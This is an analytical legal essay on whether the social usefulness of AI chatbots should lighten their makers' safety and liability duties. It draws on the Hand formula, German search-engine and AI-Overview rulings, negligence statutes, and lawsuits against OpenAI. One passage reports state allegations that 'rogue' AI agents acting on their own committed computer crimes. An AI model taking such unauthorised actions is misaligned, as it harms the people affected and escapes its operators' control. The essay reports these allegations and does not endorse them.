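# Whether the Social Value of an AI Product Should Lower Its Safety Obligations

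## The claim that a valuable AI product should face lighter safety duties

The social value of a product is its benefit to everyone, including people who neither make nor buy it. Some courts, legislatures and scholars hold that a product with great social value should face lighter duties to prevent harm than an ordinary product. The idea is older than AI, but it matters more now because companies that sell AI systems are defending lawsuits over deaths while hundreds of millions of people use the same systems for everyday tasks.

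One of those lawsuits concerns a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which a gunman killed two people and wounded six. In May 2026, the widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the dead, sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Her lawyers say the accused man, a student who has pleaded not guilty, had asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She argues that OpenAI should have built in guardrails to alert someone that police might need to investigate (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given facts available all over the internet and had encouraged nothing illegal. Its spokesman also said millions of people rely on ChatGPT for honest reasons, according to International Business Times UK's *If ChatGPT Were Human, It Would Face Murder Charges*.

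The alarm she wants is a precaution, meaning any step that reduces expected harm. OpenAI would have to screen the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong, and would sometimes report one of them. So the dispute is whether a company whose product helps millions may decline a precaution that would burden many users to protect a few people.

In court, OpenAI has mostly defended itself on grounds other than ChatGPT's usefulness. It asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, which concerns a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, the company denied that ChatGPT caused the death and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's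 *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI has appealed to usefulness in public statements instead. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2026 that almost a billion people use ChatGPT, some of them in fragile states of mind, and that its guardrails must still let all of them benefit, as reported in TechRadar's *It is genuinely hard; we need to protect vulnerable users* (2026). This becomes a legal argument once a judge has to decide how much care was enough.

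### Negligence, strict liability and the Hand formula

A duty of care is a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. The standard of care is how much precaution that duty requires in a given case. Someone who falls short of the standard and thereby causes harm is liable for negligence. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm regardless of how much care it took. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) explains that legal systems usually attach strict liability to a particular source of danger, such as a hazardous activity or a defective product, and that even strict liability covers only harm of a foreseeable type.

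In practice, the two rules differ in who bears the residual harm, the harm that still occurs after the company has taken every required precaution. Victims bear it under negligence. Strict liability makes the company pay for it instead, which gives the company a reason to consider how much of the dangerous activity to carry on, as well as how carefully to do it.

The Raine family pleaded both strict liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The strict liability claim may depend on whether ChatGPT counts as a product. OpenAI has called it a "software based service", and a commentator in the National Law Review expects that description to be decisive if a court accepts it. The negligence claim does not depend on the label in the same way, because people who provide services can also be careless.

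American judges have a well-known way of describing reasonable care in negligence cases, which comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, men from a tug readjusted the lines on a row of barges in New York Harbor. The row broke adrift, and one barge, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in it. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left some twenty-one hours earlier, so nobody noticed the leak and it sank. If the owner had been careless in leaving the barge unattended, he would recover less of his loss.

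Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault if

B < P × L.

Hand put no figures to this, but it is easy to invent some. Say an attendant costs $10 a day and a sinking costs $30,000. In a crowded harbor, leaving the barge empty for a day adds a 1 in 1,000 chance that she sinks. The expected harm is $30, and the owner should pay the attendant. In a quiet harbor, where the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $3 and he may let the man go ashore. (The attendant here prevents the whole loss. Most precautions prevent only part of it, and then the right comparison is between the cost of the precaution and the harm that it actually prevents.)

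Two details of the opinion matter for AI. First, Hand counted the bargee's loss of liberty as a burden, along with his wages, writing that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". Second, Hand did not relax the duty because the harbor's work was socially valuable, as it clearly was in January 1944. The harbor was busy because of the war, and the *Anna C* was carrying flour for whose loss the tug's owner was liable to the United States government. Hand treated the wartime traffic as a reason to expect haste and careless work, which raises P. The court held only that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, unless there was some excuse, and left the owner with a third of the loss from the sinking.

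Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, apply the formula to AI systems. They define B as the cost and effort of content filters, guardrails and human oversight, and the system's own risk scores and logs can provide evidence about P and L. The original formula doesn't specify whether B also includes the forgone benefit, meaning the usefulness lost when a company takes a precaution. If a filter costs $1 million to build and also spoils a service worth far more than that to its honest users, the outcome depends largely on whether those users' loss counts. Some courts and scholars have amended the formula to include social utility as a separate term.

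### What "lighter" can mean

A company that asks for lighter obligations may be asking for a lower standard of care, which would let it leave out a filter or an access limit that a less useful product would need.

A company may instead want a narrower duty to look for problems, one that requires it to deal with dangers it knows about but not to search for them. German courts have given search engines this kind of relief through what amounts to a notice-based duty, which requires them to check or remove content only after someone reports it. The widow in the Florida case wants the opposite, a company that watches for danger and raises the alarm.

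The company may instead want to pay less for the harm it causes. A cap on damages can leave every precaution in place and only move part of the loss from the company to the victim. Finally, the company may want a lower bar for release, with fewer tests or a shorter wait before the public gets the product. Eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026 complain that the bar is already too low. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, summarize the complaints as alleging that the company has hurried from one model to the next with too little safety testing.

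An argument for relaxing one of these duties may not justify relaxing another. If a filter really would ruin the product for honest users, that is a reason to excuse the company from installing it, but not from compensating an injured family, because paying them afterwards doesn't directly affect anyone's conversations with the chatbot. A company that expects to pay may install the filter anyway, but the strength of this effect is an empirical question. Similarly, if dangerous users are very hard to find among hundreds of millions, that supports a narrower duty to search for them but has no bearing on dangers the company can already detect. The Raine family press this point, alleging that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. An argument for early release can even support a heavier duty to monitor the product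 afterwards, since the company has tested it less.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi treat precaution and compensation as separate issues. They want courts to consider AI's social utility when setting the standard of care, which would lower that standard. They also want a guarantee fund, financed at least partly by the AI industry, to compensate people whose lawsuits are unlikely to succeed because nobody could have foreseen the harm. Someone can therefore consistently favor less precaution and more compensation.

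Much of the current litigation falls outside all four kinds of relief. The main charge in the state suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. Telling customers the truth about a risk does not make a product less useful, so it is hard to see how the product's social value could excuse a company from telling them.

### The case for lighter duties

Safety precautions can make a product less useful. In an October 2025 post quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* (2025), Altman said that restrictions meant to protect people in distress had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". He announced that the company would relax most of them because it now had better tools.

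Some arithmetic supports the complaint. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector caught 99% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else. Out of a million users, it would find 1,485 of the 1,500 who show such signs and flag 9,985 others, so about seven in eight flags would be mistakes. The ratio would be worse for people planning a shooting, who are presumably far rarer. How much this matters depends on what follows a flag. An unneeded helpline number does very little harm compared with an unneeded visit from the police.

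Still, a precaution can reduce harm without restricting the product for everyone. In the same post, OpenAI reported that it had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%, largely by training the model to recognize distress and respond to it better. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model met the standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI gave no figure for how much, if at all, the changes made the model less useful to other users, so the size of any trade-off is unknown.

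Makers also create external benefits, which are benefits to others that the makers are not paid for. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a statement about copyright rather than safety, cites users who benefit the wider public by speeding up scientific discovery and improving health care. When a scientist pays for a subscription, patients who have never paid OpenAI may also gain from what she finds.

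Suppose a product brings society benefits worth 100 after production costs, of which the maker keeps 30, and causes harm worth 40 even with every reasonable precaution. Society is better off by 60, but a maker that has to pay for all the harm loses 10 and withdraws the product. This is a respectable argument, but only against strict liability. Under negligence, a maker that takes reasonable precautions owes nothing for the remaining harm and keeps its 30. Even under strict liability, a public grant of slightly more than 10 would keep the product on the market while victims still received full compensation.

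The remaining argument is that delay harms people the product would have helped. Erdélyi and Erdélyi warn that uncertainty about liability could make society wait for AI's benefits or miss some of them. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users and mentions people navigating complicated healthcare systems. Someone who finds the right clinic in September instead of March because a regulator held the product back has suffered a real loss, and nobody will ever sue on her behalf. How much she loses depends on what she could use in the meantime. If last year's model is still available, she loses only the improvement.

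### The case against

If the law excuses a company from taking a precaution because its chatbot is so useful, families like Chabba's suffer for the convenience of the chatbot's users. Chabba was a 45-year-old father of two, and his widow's complaint concerns what ChatGPT told somebody else. The Florida Attorney General, who has also sued OpenAI, makes a harsher version of this argument. He alleges that the company exploited users' data and safety to raise its market value from about $17 billion to over $850 billion in less than four years.

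That is an allegation, and a high valuation is not evidence of fault. It does make it harder to argue that a company cannot afford to compensate people. Large benefits are, if anything, a reason to pay, since one dollar a year for each of 900 million users would come to $900 million. Defenders of lighter duties can reply that the benefits of AI spread so widely that the people at risk share in them. That may be true on average, but the reply holds only to the extent that the people who benefit are also the people exposed to the danger, and a man killed by a stranger may have gained nothing.

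The other objection applies only to general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. These models have shared capabilities, which serve both beneficial and harmful uses. The Florida case involves a very ordinary one, since telling someone when the student union is busiest can help a student find a quiet time for lunch or help a gunman find a crowd. In their suits, the states complain about "rogue" agents, AI systems that act on their own and, the states say, have committed computer crimes. The more advanced capability here is working through a long task unsupervised, which makes an agent more valuable to an honest customer but also lets it do more damage when it goes wrong.

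If usefulness and danger both grow with capability, the most capable models may be both the most useful and the most dangerous. A rule that relaxes precautions in proportion to social value would relax them most for those models. In the barge case, a busier harbor meant both more value and more risk, and Hand called for more care.

But shared capability also strengthens the company's complaint about blunt filters. If the same ability produces both the benefit and the harm, a precaution that suppresses the ability removes both. Which of the two considerations matters more depends on whether developers can separate the harmful uses from the good ones without too much expense or lost benefit. That will differ between capabilities, so a general verdict on "valuable AI" is unlikely to be right.

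### The order of the decisions

A judge, legislator, regulator or company safety lead who has to rule on the claim can start by checking whether the service belongs to a class that courts already protect as socially desired, because precedent may then settle much of the matter. If it doesn't, the next step is to establish what negligence and product law let a court count as usefulness. The decision-maker can then weigh costs against harms, one precaution at a time and with numbers. When a precaution looks too expensive, they should test whether the product could be made less dangerous without losing its benefit. They also need to consider separately who gains and who bears the risk, because totals don't show this. Some harms are too large to leave to lawsuits after the event, so someone has to set a safety threshold for them before release. The last step is to choose the form of relief, if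 the benefit deserves support at all, and a lighter duty is only one of the options.

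## Check whether the service is one that courts protect as socially desired

The clearest judicial statement that social value can reduce a duty comes from Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH). In case VI ZR 489/16, decided on 27 February 2018, the plaintiffs worked in IT services, and Google's search results linked to pages with abusive remarks about them. They wanted Google to stop linking to the pages, filter out certain combinations of words, name the authors and pay compensation. The BGH (2018) rejected all their claims.

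LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, had to decide whether Google's AI summaries deserve the same protection as search engines. It quoted a passage setting out the doctrine behind that protection (paragraph 34). According to the passage, people cannot make sensible use of the internet without search engines, because it contains more data than anyone can survey. Judges should therefore not create a duty to check content if that duty would endanger search engines or make them disproportionately hard to run. A general duty to check content would threaten a business model "approved by the legal order and socially desired".

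Instead of requiring search engines to check pages in advance, the BGH required them to act only when someone notifies them of a specific violation that is obvious at first glance. The court's examples include child pornography, calls to violence, clear cases of mistaken identity and pages whose author has already lost a final judgment. The remarks about the plaintiffs were crude, but they were part of a quarrel about an internet forum. Google could not tell at a glance that they were illegal, so it had breached no duty and owed the plaintiffs no compensation.

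The court was worried about overblocking. Google usually has no legal relationship with the person who wrote a page. If it were liable whenever it guessed wrong, it would tend to remove the link in every doubtful case, making lawful pages practically impossible to find. A whole article would disappear from the search results because of one bad sentence. In Hand formula terms, the BGH counted the lost benefit to readers and writers as part of the burden of the precaution, but did not quantify it.

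### The EU rules around the doctrine

All this is German case law, and EU law contains no general rule like it. The EU's protection for hosts, first in the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 and now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, covers companies that store information for their users. A host is not liable for illegal material until it knows of it, and then it has to act quickly. Article 8 of the same Act forbids any general obligation to monitor. Neither article asks how valuable the service is. A forum for sharing jokes gets the same exemption as an archive of medical research, because the law looks at the role that the company plays. (Section 230, the American statute, also protects services regardless of their social value.)

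The German doctrine applies to questions that the EU rules leave to national courts. As LG München I points out, Article 6 still allows a court to order a service to stop or prevent an infringement. The BGH introduced the idea of a socially desired business model when deciding how much prevention such an order may require.

The EU Court of Justice has also limited such orders. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), a case about sellers offering infringing goods on eBay, it held that courts may order a marketplace to prevent further infringements but may not make it monitor all the data of every customer. It also held that a marketplace loses the hosting exemption if it takes an active part in the sales, for example by optimizing or promoting the sellers' offers. So in EU law a company can lose protection by making its service more helpful, which is a problem for any AI company that hopes to rely on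 the exemption, because its product is meant to help users.

Features also mattered in two BGH rulings on RapidShare, a service that let people store files and share the download links. In 2012, in a case about the video game *Alone in the Dark*, the BGH accepted that the service had many lawful uses and that its business model did not aim at piracy. RapidShare had to prevent further copies of a work after a notice, but it had no general duty to check uploads. A year later, in a case the music rights society GEMA brought over more than 4,800 works, the court looked more closely at how RapidShare made money. Storage was free, and customers paid for faster and more frequent downloads, which suited people downloading pirated films and music. Users could also stay anonymous. The court concluded that these features encouraged infringement on a large scale, and it required RapidShare to search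 the web regularly for collections of links to pirated files on its servers.

RapidShare was as useful for lawful purposes in 2013 as in 2012, but its duty grew because the court had found that particular design choices made the harm more likely. The EU Court of Justice reasoned similarly in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), which concerned a video platform and a file host. It held that a platform does not become liable merely because it knows generally that some users share pirated works, but may become liable if it offers tools intended for illegal sharing or has a business model that encourages such sharing.

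If a feature of an AI product raises the risk without doing much for honest users, a court that follows the RapidShare rulings can require the company to take more care over that feature, even if the product as a whole is lawful and valuable. The court can leave the company's obligations for the rest of the product unchanged.

### Autocomplete, where the words were Google's own

Generative AI writes its own text, whereas search engines and file hosts pass on what other people have written. The closest German precedent for generated text is a case about autocomplete. In May 2010 the founder of a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics noticed that Google was completing his name with "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He denied any connection with either, and he and his company said that no search result linked him to them.

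The lower courts dismissed the claim, reading the suggestions as a true report of what other people had typed. The BGH disagreed in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013). It held that the suggestions were a statement about the man, because users expect a suggestion to relate to the name they are typing. They were also Google's own content, because Google's software had combined the words, so the exemption for hosts did not apply.

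The BGH still gave Google a notice-based duty rather than full responsibility. The judges said that writing and running the software was a lawful business activity, and that Google could be at fault only for taking too few precautions. They noted that Google ran the feature for its own profit, but that it also improved search for users. Checking every suggestion in advance would make a search engine with this feature impossible to run, or at least unreasonably difficult. Once a victim reports a violation, Google has to prevent such violations in future. The court did not limit this duty to obvious cases, although it did set that limit for ordinary search results five years later.

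### What the protection depends on

The 2018 ruling relies on facts about search engines that other useful services may not share. Search engines are essential because people cannot use the internet properly without them. Their operators cannot realistically check the content, which comes from strangers. And someone harmed by a page can still sue the person who wrote it.

The possibility of suing the author is the least secure of these. The BGH did not list it as a requirement, and it said of data-protection claims that a victim need not pursue the website before the search engine. In practice the right may also be of little use. The plaintiffs in that case had asked Google to identify the authors and had lost on that point too. Still, the right helps explain why the result is tolerable. If nobody could be held liable for the page, a rule that excused the search engine would leave the victim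 without a remedy, however desirable the search engine was.

Autocomplete meets only one of the three conditions, which is that Google could not check every suggestion beforehand. People can use the internet without suggested search terms, and there was no author to sue because thousands of anonymous searches and Google's software had produced the phrase. Meeting that one condition was enough to earn Google a notice-based duty, though a stricter one than it later got for search results. It seems best to treat the conditions as matters of degree, so that a service that meets all of them gets the lightest duty and a service that meets one gets an intermediate duty.

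### Google's AI Overviews in Munich

An AI Overview is a summary that Google's generative AI writes and places with the search results. In January 2026 somebody typed the name of an online bookshop into Google together with "Betrugsmasche", the German for a scam, which autocomplete had suggested. The overview stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices, described subscription traps and frequent changes of name, and advised readers on what to do. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the shop or the Munich publishing house that owns it.

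The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address, so the lawyers used its online form. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. It later showed a different text that warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious business. On 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26, LG München I granted most of the interim injunction that the publisher and a subsidiary requested, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach.

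Google argued that it was still only running a search engine, so it had to act only on notice of an obvious violation, and that the complaint had not shown one. The court rejected this in paragraphs 37 to 47 of the judgment, where it compared AI Overviews with both BGH cases.

It first considered whether Google could check the text. A search engine cannot be expected to investigate millions of other people's websites. But an overview is a new statement that Google's own system puts together from a few pages, and Google can compare it with those pages, automatically if necessary. In this case the comparison would have exposed the error, because none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the dubious company.

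This is persuasive for errors of that kind. The check would be much less useful where a source is wrong and the overview repeats the error, because the overview and the source would agree. The court also did not estimate how much it would cost to compare every overview with its sources, or how many good overviews a cautious checker would suppress. It decided that checking was possible but did not decide how much checking would be reasonable.

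The court then distinguished useful from essential. It said that many people may welcome AI Overviews and find that they make searching easier, but that the list of links already makes the flood of data usable. Suppose it takes an hour to find a fact in a library, five minutes with a list of links and one minute with an overview. The links save fifty-five minutes and the overview saves another four. Those four minutes matter a lot when hundreds of millions of people save them every day, but anyone who loses the overview still has the links. Whether a service is essential therefore depends on what people would use in its place, which can't be determined from the number of users.

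This test has two difficulties. Autocomplete would fail it, yet the BGH protected autocomplete in 2013. The result also depends on how broadly the service is defined. The BGH asked what advance checking would do to a search engine that included autocomplete, while the Munich court asked whether people could search without the feature at issue. A company will prefer to describe its service as one large, indispensable product, and a claimant will prefer to single out the feature that caused the harm. The Munich approach better fits the purpose of the inquiry, which is to find out what would be lost by imposing a duty, because a duty attached to one feature puts that feature at risk and rarely the whole service.

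The other difficulty is that what counts as essential changes over time. Google also offers an AI Mode, in which people ask the AI questions directly. If most people came to search that way and the ordinary list of links largely disappeared, AI answers could become as indispensable as search engines were in 2018. A court would then have to ask whether the public had chosen to stop using the links or the company had taken them away. If the company had taken them away, it would be odd to reward it with a lighter duty.

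Google's lawyers also said at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search. LG München I gave this no weight because Google had neither explained it nor offered evidence for it. In 2018 the BGH had reasoned from the general nature of search engines, but the Munich judges expected the company to prove its case. That seems right for a new product, since only the company has the figures on what checking would cost.

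Google also undermined its claim that the feature is useful by arguing that users know AI can be wrong and can follow the links to check. The court replied that people are liable for false statements even when readers could have looked further, as newspapers are for misleading front pages. It also said that if everyone had to verify every overview, the feature would be much less useful than Google claimed. A company that appeals to the social value of its product weakens that argument if it also says that nobody should rely on the product.

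Finally, the court considered what recourse victims would have. The publisher could not sue the websites the overview drew on, because none of them had made the false statement. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, a victim whose case needed some investigation would have no one to turn to. The court said the EU's AI Act did not solve this problem, because it only lets such victims complain to a supervisory authority.

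The ruling is less drastic than it may sound. In paragraph 45 the judges left open whether a duty to check an overview begins only when somebody reports it, because the publisher had complained twice and Google had still not compared the text with its sources. They firmly rejected the further limit to obvious violations. A notice-based duty without that limit is roughly what the BGH imposed on autocomplete in 2013. But the court also classed Google as directly responsible for the overview and denied it the "notice and takedown" privilege of search engines, so a later court could read the judgment as imposing liability for a false statement even before anyone reports it. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability far from ordinary.

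### Berlin, Hamburg and the appeals

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took a different view of whose words the same feature contains. In LG Berlin II (2026), case 52 O 62/26 eV, a perfume company unsuccessfully sought an injunction under trade mark and competition law after its brands appeared in AI answers about "Duftzwillinge", cheaper perfumes that imitate well-known ones.

A company infringes a trade mark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication and has some control over that use. The Berlin judges held that neither was true of Google. They said that an ordinary user understands an AI answer as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create its own content. The answer depends on what other people have published and which of that material fits the question, while Google only provides the technical conditions. The competition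 claim failed because a search engine and a perfume seller do not compete.

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's note on the two decisions, treats them as two sides of an emerging debate about responsibility for AI answers. The decisions answer different legal questions, though they do conflict on how an ordinary user sees an AI answer and how much influence Google has over it. The perfume company did not complain that the AI had invented anything, and it expressly said its case was not about a failure to act after a notice. LG Berlin II never mentions the socially desired business model, and had no need to. Its judgment is therefore weak support for a company that wants lighter duties because its AI is valuable. At most, it helps the company argue that AI answers are other people's content, which is hard to argue when the AI has said something no source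 contains.

In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against Elon Musk's company xAI after its chatbot, Grok, posted on X that the campaign group Campact was funded with taxpayers' money. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement because it had appeared on Grok's account. A post under the chatbot's own name is easier to attribute to the company than a summary surrounded by links, because readers have less reason to think they are looking at search results.

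None of these decisions settles German law. Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), so anyone relying on the ruling would first need to check what the higher regional court has done. All three cases were applications for interim relief, and German procedure does not allow appeals to the BGH in such cases. So the BGH, which created the doctrine, will probably not decide whether it covers generative AI until somebody brings a full action.

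### Feng's proposal for notice-based duties

In *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs Drawing Experience on Internet Intermediary*, Chuqi Feng argues for treating AI providers much more like hosts. Feng, a doctoral candidate in Munich, wrote the proposal in 2025, before the Munich judgment. The proposal covers damage to reputation and copyright infringement, which the EU Product Liability Directive leaves out. Feng accepts that the hosting exemption does not apply directly, because users have not asked the company to store the AI's answers, but suggests borrowing the idea behind the exemption.

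Feng starts from the claim that the AI system, not the provider, produces the harmful text, in ways the provider can't fully foresee. The provider can then be at fault only for neglecting a precaution, and what it should have done depends on what it knew. In general, it would have to act when a rights-holder or victim sends a notice, or when the output is so plainly illegal that it should have noticed. It would then have to stop the same output from appearing again. Feng adds that voluntary filtering should not count as proof of knowledge, since otherwise a company could lower its legal risk by not filtering.

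The duty would vary along the supply chain. A company that offers a chatbot to the public would have to respond to notices from victims and from "trusted flaggers", organizations with a recognized role in reporting illegal content. A company that supplies a model to other businesses, or releases it as open source, would not have to filter outputs or respond to notices, even from victims, because its business customers decide what the model is for and can better foresee what will go wrong. A provider that releases a model for non-commercial use only, and actively prevents commercial use, could also argue for reduced liability.

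For risky applications, Feng would instead require monitoring even when the provider has received no notice. The example is a Chinese case about a platform where users could train and share small add-on models. The prompt "Ultraman" did not directly produce the well-known character with the basic model alone, but it did so consistently with an add-on that users had trained on pictures of him. Anyone on the platform could reuse that add-on. The court in Hangzhou held that this justified a higher standard of care. As in the second RapidShare case, a particular feature had raised the risk and made the harm easier to predict.

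In an earlier German case, the Kiel Regional Court held a business information portal directly responsible for errors in its automated company profiles, whether or not it knew of them. Feng argues that this demands too much because it could force providers to monitor every output, which might be technically unfeasible and disproportionately expensive.

Feng bases the proposal on the freedom to run a business, users' freedom of expression and the small burden of acting on a notice, not on a claim that generative AI is essential. These grounds bring it close to the autocomplete ruling, which also rested on the difficulty of checking in advance, but they don't support the lighter duty that search engines have for other people's pages. Yet Feng would limit a provider's obligation to investigate to clearly apparent illegality, which is close to the limit that the Munich court rejected because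 it would leave some victims without help.

The case for relief is strongest where the provider cannot check the model's outputs. Someone who publishes a model for download never sees what it writes on other people's computers. A company that runs the model on its own servers for business customers can check, because the outputs pass through its machines. Feng groups the two together because the customer controls the purpose. But the company running the servers can still check the outputs when the customer controls the purpose. By Feng's own principle that duties should follow control, that company ought to keep some duties.

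The arrangement also affects whether the victim has anyone else to sue. If a bank builds a customer service chatbot on somebody else's model and it defames a customer, the customer can sue the bank, so excusing the model's developer does little damage. If an anonymous person downloads an open model and uses it to produce defamatory articles, the victim may have nobody they can realistically sue. And when a company offers its own chatbot to the public, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, there is no separate author. The notice-based duty would then let the victim stop a repetition, but the victim would still bear the residual harm done before the notice.

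The lighter treatment of non-commercial models has the weakest basis. A free model is more likely to create external benefits, which is a reason for public support. Feng compares it with gifts and loans, where German law holds a donor or lender liable only for intent and gross negligence. But those rules govern what a donor or lender owes the recipient. If a free model generates a false claim that someone committed fraud, that person has received nothing from the provider, and the claim does the same damage as one from a paid model.

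### Harm that comes before any notice

All the German cases concern reputations or intellectual property. A notice can help a lot in such cases because the false statement is likely to appear again, the victim can find and report it, and removing it stops most of the further damage. Notices work less well for generative AI. LG Berlin II noted that Google's AI composes a new answer for every query, so the same answer may not come back. Deleting one text may not prevent a slightly different version from appearing later. If a chatbot makes the accusation in a private conversation, the person it accuses may never hear of it.

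A notice-based duty would not have helped Tiru Chabba, who died in the Florida State University shooting, because he had no way of knowing what ChatGPT allegedly told the gunman and so could not have reported it. His widow could complain only after his death. She can in principle sue the gunman, but a judgment against him would not undo the harm, whereas an order against the author of a web page can get the page removed. German precedent does not bind an American court. If an American court adopted the reasoning, OpenAI would have to show that people could not manage without ChatGPT, or without the feature at issue, and that the company could not check what its own system was writing.

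In the autocomplete case, the BGH considered Google's service useful to the public and generally did not require Google to screen its suggestions in advance. But it said that preventive filters may be necessary and feasible for certain areas, such as child pornography. A company whose chatbot answers questions about weapons or suicide would therefore find little in the German cases to excuse it from screening for those dangers in advance.

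## Check what negligence and product law let a court count as usefulness

If no precedent protects the service as a class, its usefulness can still matter under the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. Courts have credited some benefits and ignored others, and they have focused mostly on the benefit that a precaution would destroy, which may be a small part of what the product does.

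### Negligence rules that name social value

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American case law called Restatements, which courts often follow but are free to reject. Its Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965) makes social value part of the definition of negligence. Under section 291, a person is negligent if the risk of an act outweighs its utility, or the utility of the particular way of doing it. To assess utility under section 292, a court considers the social value of the interest that the conduct serves, the chance that the conduct will serve it, and the chance that a less dangerous course would serve it adequately. Section 293 has a similar list for assessing risk, which includes the social value of the interests in danger.

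Suppose a chatbot talks with lonely people, a few of whom are suicidal. Its conversations comfort 400 of every 1,000 users, and a version that steers anyone in crisis toward a helpline would comfort 390. Under section 292, the company can count only the additional ten people in favor of the riskier design, because the safer version would comfort the other 390. A court would have to weigh the comfort of those ten against the lives of the suicidal users.

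The standard English example is *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954). Firemen needed a heavy jack to free a woman trapped under a vehicle, but the only lorry fitted to carry it was out, so the officer in charge had them load it onto an ordinary one. When the driver braked suddenly, the jack moved and injured a fireman. The Court of Appeal dismissed his claim. Lord Justice Denning said that a court must balance the risk against the end to be achieved, and that the fireman would have won if the accident had happened in a business with no emergency. Making a profit, he said, is very different from "the human end to save life or limb". He added that fire engines should still stop at red lights, because the danger of driving through is too great.

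An AI company could rely on *Watt* if a precaution would have stopped its product from helping in an emergency. A filter that blocks every question about overdoses, for instance, would also block someone trying to save a friend. *Watt* would be much less help to the company in defending a feature that keeps subscribers talking.

In *Tomlinson v Congleton Borough Council* (2003), an eighteen-year-old broke his neck diving into shallow water at a lake in a country park. The council had banned swimming and put up signs. It also planned to plant over the sandy beaches so that nobody would be tempted to swim, but had not yet found the money. The House of Lords rejected the young man's claim. Lord Hoffmann included the social value of the activity among the things a court must balance. He had in mind the families who sunbathed and paddled there without endangering anyone, and who would have lost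 that pleasure if the council had planted over the beaches.

This is close to Altman's complaint that restrictions for people in distress spoil ChatGPT for everyone else. But the Lords also reasoned that an adult who dives into a lake has chosen an obvious risk. Lord Hoffmann made an exception for people who have no genuine and informed choice, and for children who can't recognize the danger. Adam Raine was sixteen, and Tiru Chabba made no choice about ChatGPT.

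Section 1 of the Compensation Act 2006 put similar reasoning into a statute for England and Wales. A court may consider whether requiring a precaution might prevent a desirable activity, wholly or partly, or discourage people from helping to run it. In New South Wales, by contrast, a court must consider "the social utility of the activity that creates the risk of harm" under section 5B(2)(d) of the Civil Liability Act 2002, along with the probability and seriousness of the harm and the burden of precautions.

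An English judge considers how the precaution would affect the activity, while an Australian judge considers the activity's utility whether or not the precaution would reduce it. A company in Australia might therefore claim credit for a benefit that the precaution would leave intact. But if a chatbot can refuse to discuss methods of suicide and still help people with their tax returns, its help with tax returns is no reason to let it discuss those methods. The Act sets no weight for social utility, so a judge can deal with this problem by giving it very little. Section 5C helps defendants more, because it counts the burden of guarding against similar risks for which the defendant is responsible as part of the burden of a precaution. An AI company that had to screen conversations about one poison could therefore count the cost of screening for all comparable poisons.

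### Usefulness in the test for design defects

Negligence concerns how a company behaved, while product liability concerns the thing it sold. A maker can be held liable for a design defect, which is a fault in the design shared by every unit. American courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The risk-utility test weighs a design's dangers against its usefulness.

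In 1973 John Wade, an American law professor, drew up the best-known list of factors for the risk-utility test. The first is the product's usefulness to the user and to the public as a whole, which would help OpenAI enormously if it were the only factor. Wade also listed the likelihood and seriousness of injury, whether a safer substitute would meet the same need, and whether the maker could remove the danger without making the product less useful or too expensive. The remaining factors are whether users are aware of the danger, whether they can avoid it, and whether the maker could spread the loss through its prices or through insurance. A company with hundreds of millions of users is well placed to spread losses, so its popularity counts against it on that factor, even though it also helps show that the product is useful.

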